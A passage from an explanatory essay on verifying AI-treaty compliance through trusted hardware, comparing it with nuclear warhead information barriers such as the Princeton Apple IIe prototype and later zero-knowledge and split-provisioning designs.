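Voting also doesn't protect secrecy, since any of the three chips could leak the prover's data. The prover would still have to restrict and monitor everything the chips sent out, as it would with a single chip from the verifier. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding manufacturers may also increase the risk that a single compromised processor sabotages the accelerator.

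### Nuclear measuring devices

Arms-control researchers spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics because they wanted to confirm that an object was a real warhead without revealing its design. A radiation measurement can confirm that a warhead is real, but the full result would give away secrets. The researchers therefore worked on information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show only whether the object passed or failed.

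Kütt and Glaser (2019) review these efforts in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. One American system, built to support talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers. A joint project that Britain and Norway began in 2007 came much closer to what Baker and colleagues recommend for AI. It used a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and the two countries published the software and circuit diagrams. Even so, Kütt and Glaser concluded that nobody had produced a system that a host would allow near its weapons and an inspector would fully trust.

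To make the hardware easier to trust, researchers at Princeton built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, whose 6502 processor is a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors. Such a weak processor has little room for a hidden program. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet thought of. Enthusiasts have since photographed the 6502 and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so it may be the best understood microprocessor in the world.

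The prototype recorded about 262,000 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorted them into 12 energy ranges, and compared the totals with those from a reference object. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium source added. The results fell into two clearly separate groups. The software took up only about 4,000 bytes.

Kütt and Glaser tested radioactive sources in a laboratory, not warheads, and left unsolved the important problem of how an inspector could confirm that a part labelled 6502 really was one. Every transistor in the 6502 is known, but the package hides the die. They planned to look into X-ray microscopes for this, or ways of proving a chip's age. Glaser has also worked on storing the secret reference measurement on punched cards, so that this part of the system needs no electronic memory.

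A processor as simple as the 6502 could read a power sensor, but it couldn't monitor a network. A 10-gigabit-per-second link delivers about 1,250 bytes during each cycle of the Apple's one-megahertz clock. A hashing chip needs many more transistors, and they must be much smaller.

Other nuclear researchers have tried to keep secrets out of digital electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experimental test of one such method. The host preloads the detectors with the reverse of the expected measurement, so a genuine warhead brings them all to the same level and the inspector learns only that it matches. The method needs at least one warhead that everyone accepts as real. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an analogue device that could tell highly enriched uranium from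 a depleted-uranium fake. The paper also notes that nobody can yet completely inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a micrometre. Chips made on 28-nanometre and 180-nanometre processes both have features far below that size.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes a newer American design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret measurements and the inspector supplies the firmware. Each side also brings its own device for receiving the result. The host then knows that the inspector's electronics never touch the secrets, and the inspector knows which program is meant to be running. An AI treaty could try something similar, with a prover's chip running the verifier's firmware, but the verifier would still need evidence that the chip was running it faithfully.

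None of these devices was essential to the treaties that worked. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons, which caught the few known attempts at serious violations. These systems relied mostly on satellites, declarations and on-site inspections with simple measurements. Under New START, inspectors' radiation detectors were basic neutron counters, used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

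Inspectors could keep their electronics that simple because missiles are large and countable. Accelerators are countable too, so simple methods could help enforce a limit on how many a state has. Enforcing a rule about what the accelerators compute depends much more on chips, and the nuclear record has no example of a complex chip that both sides came to trust.
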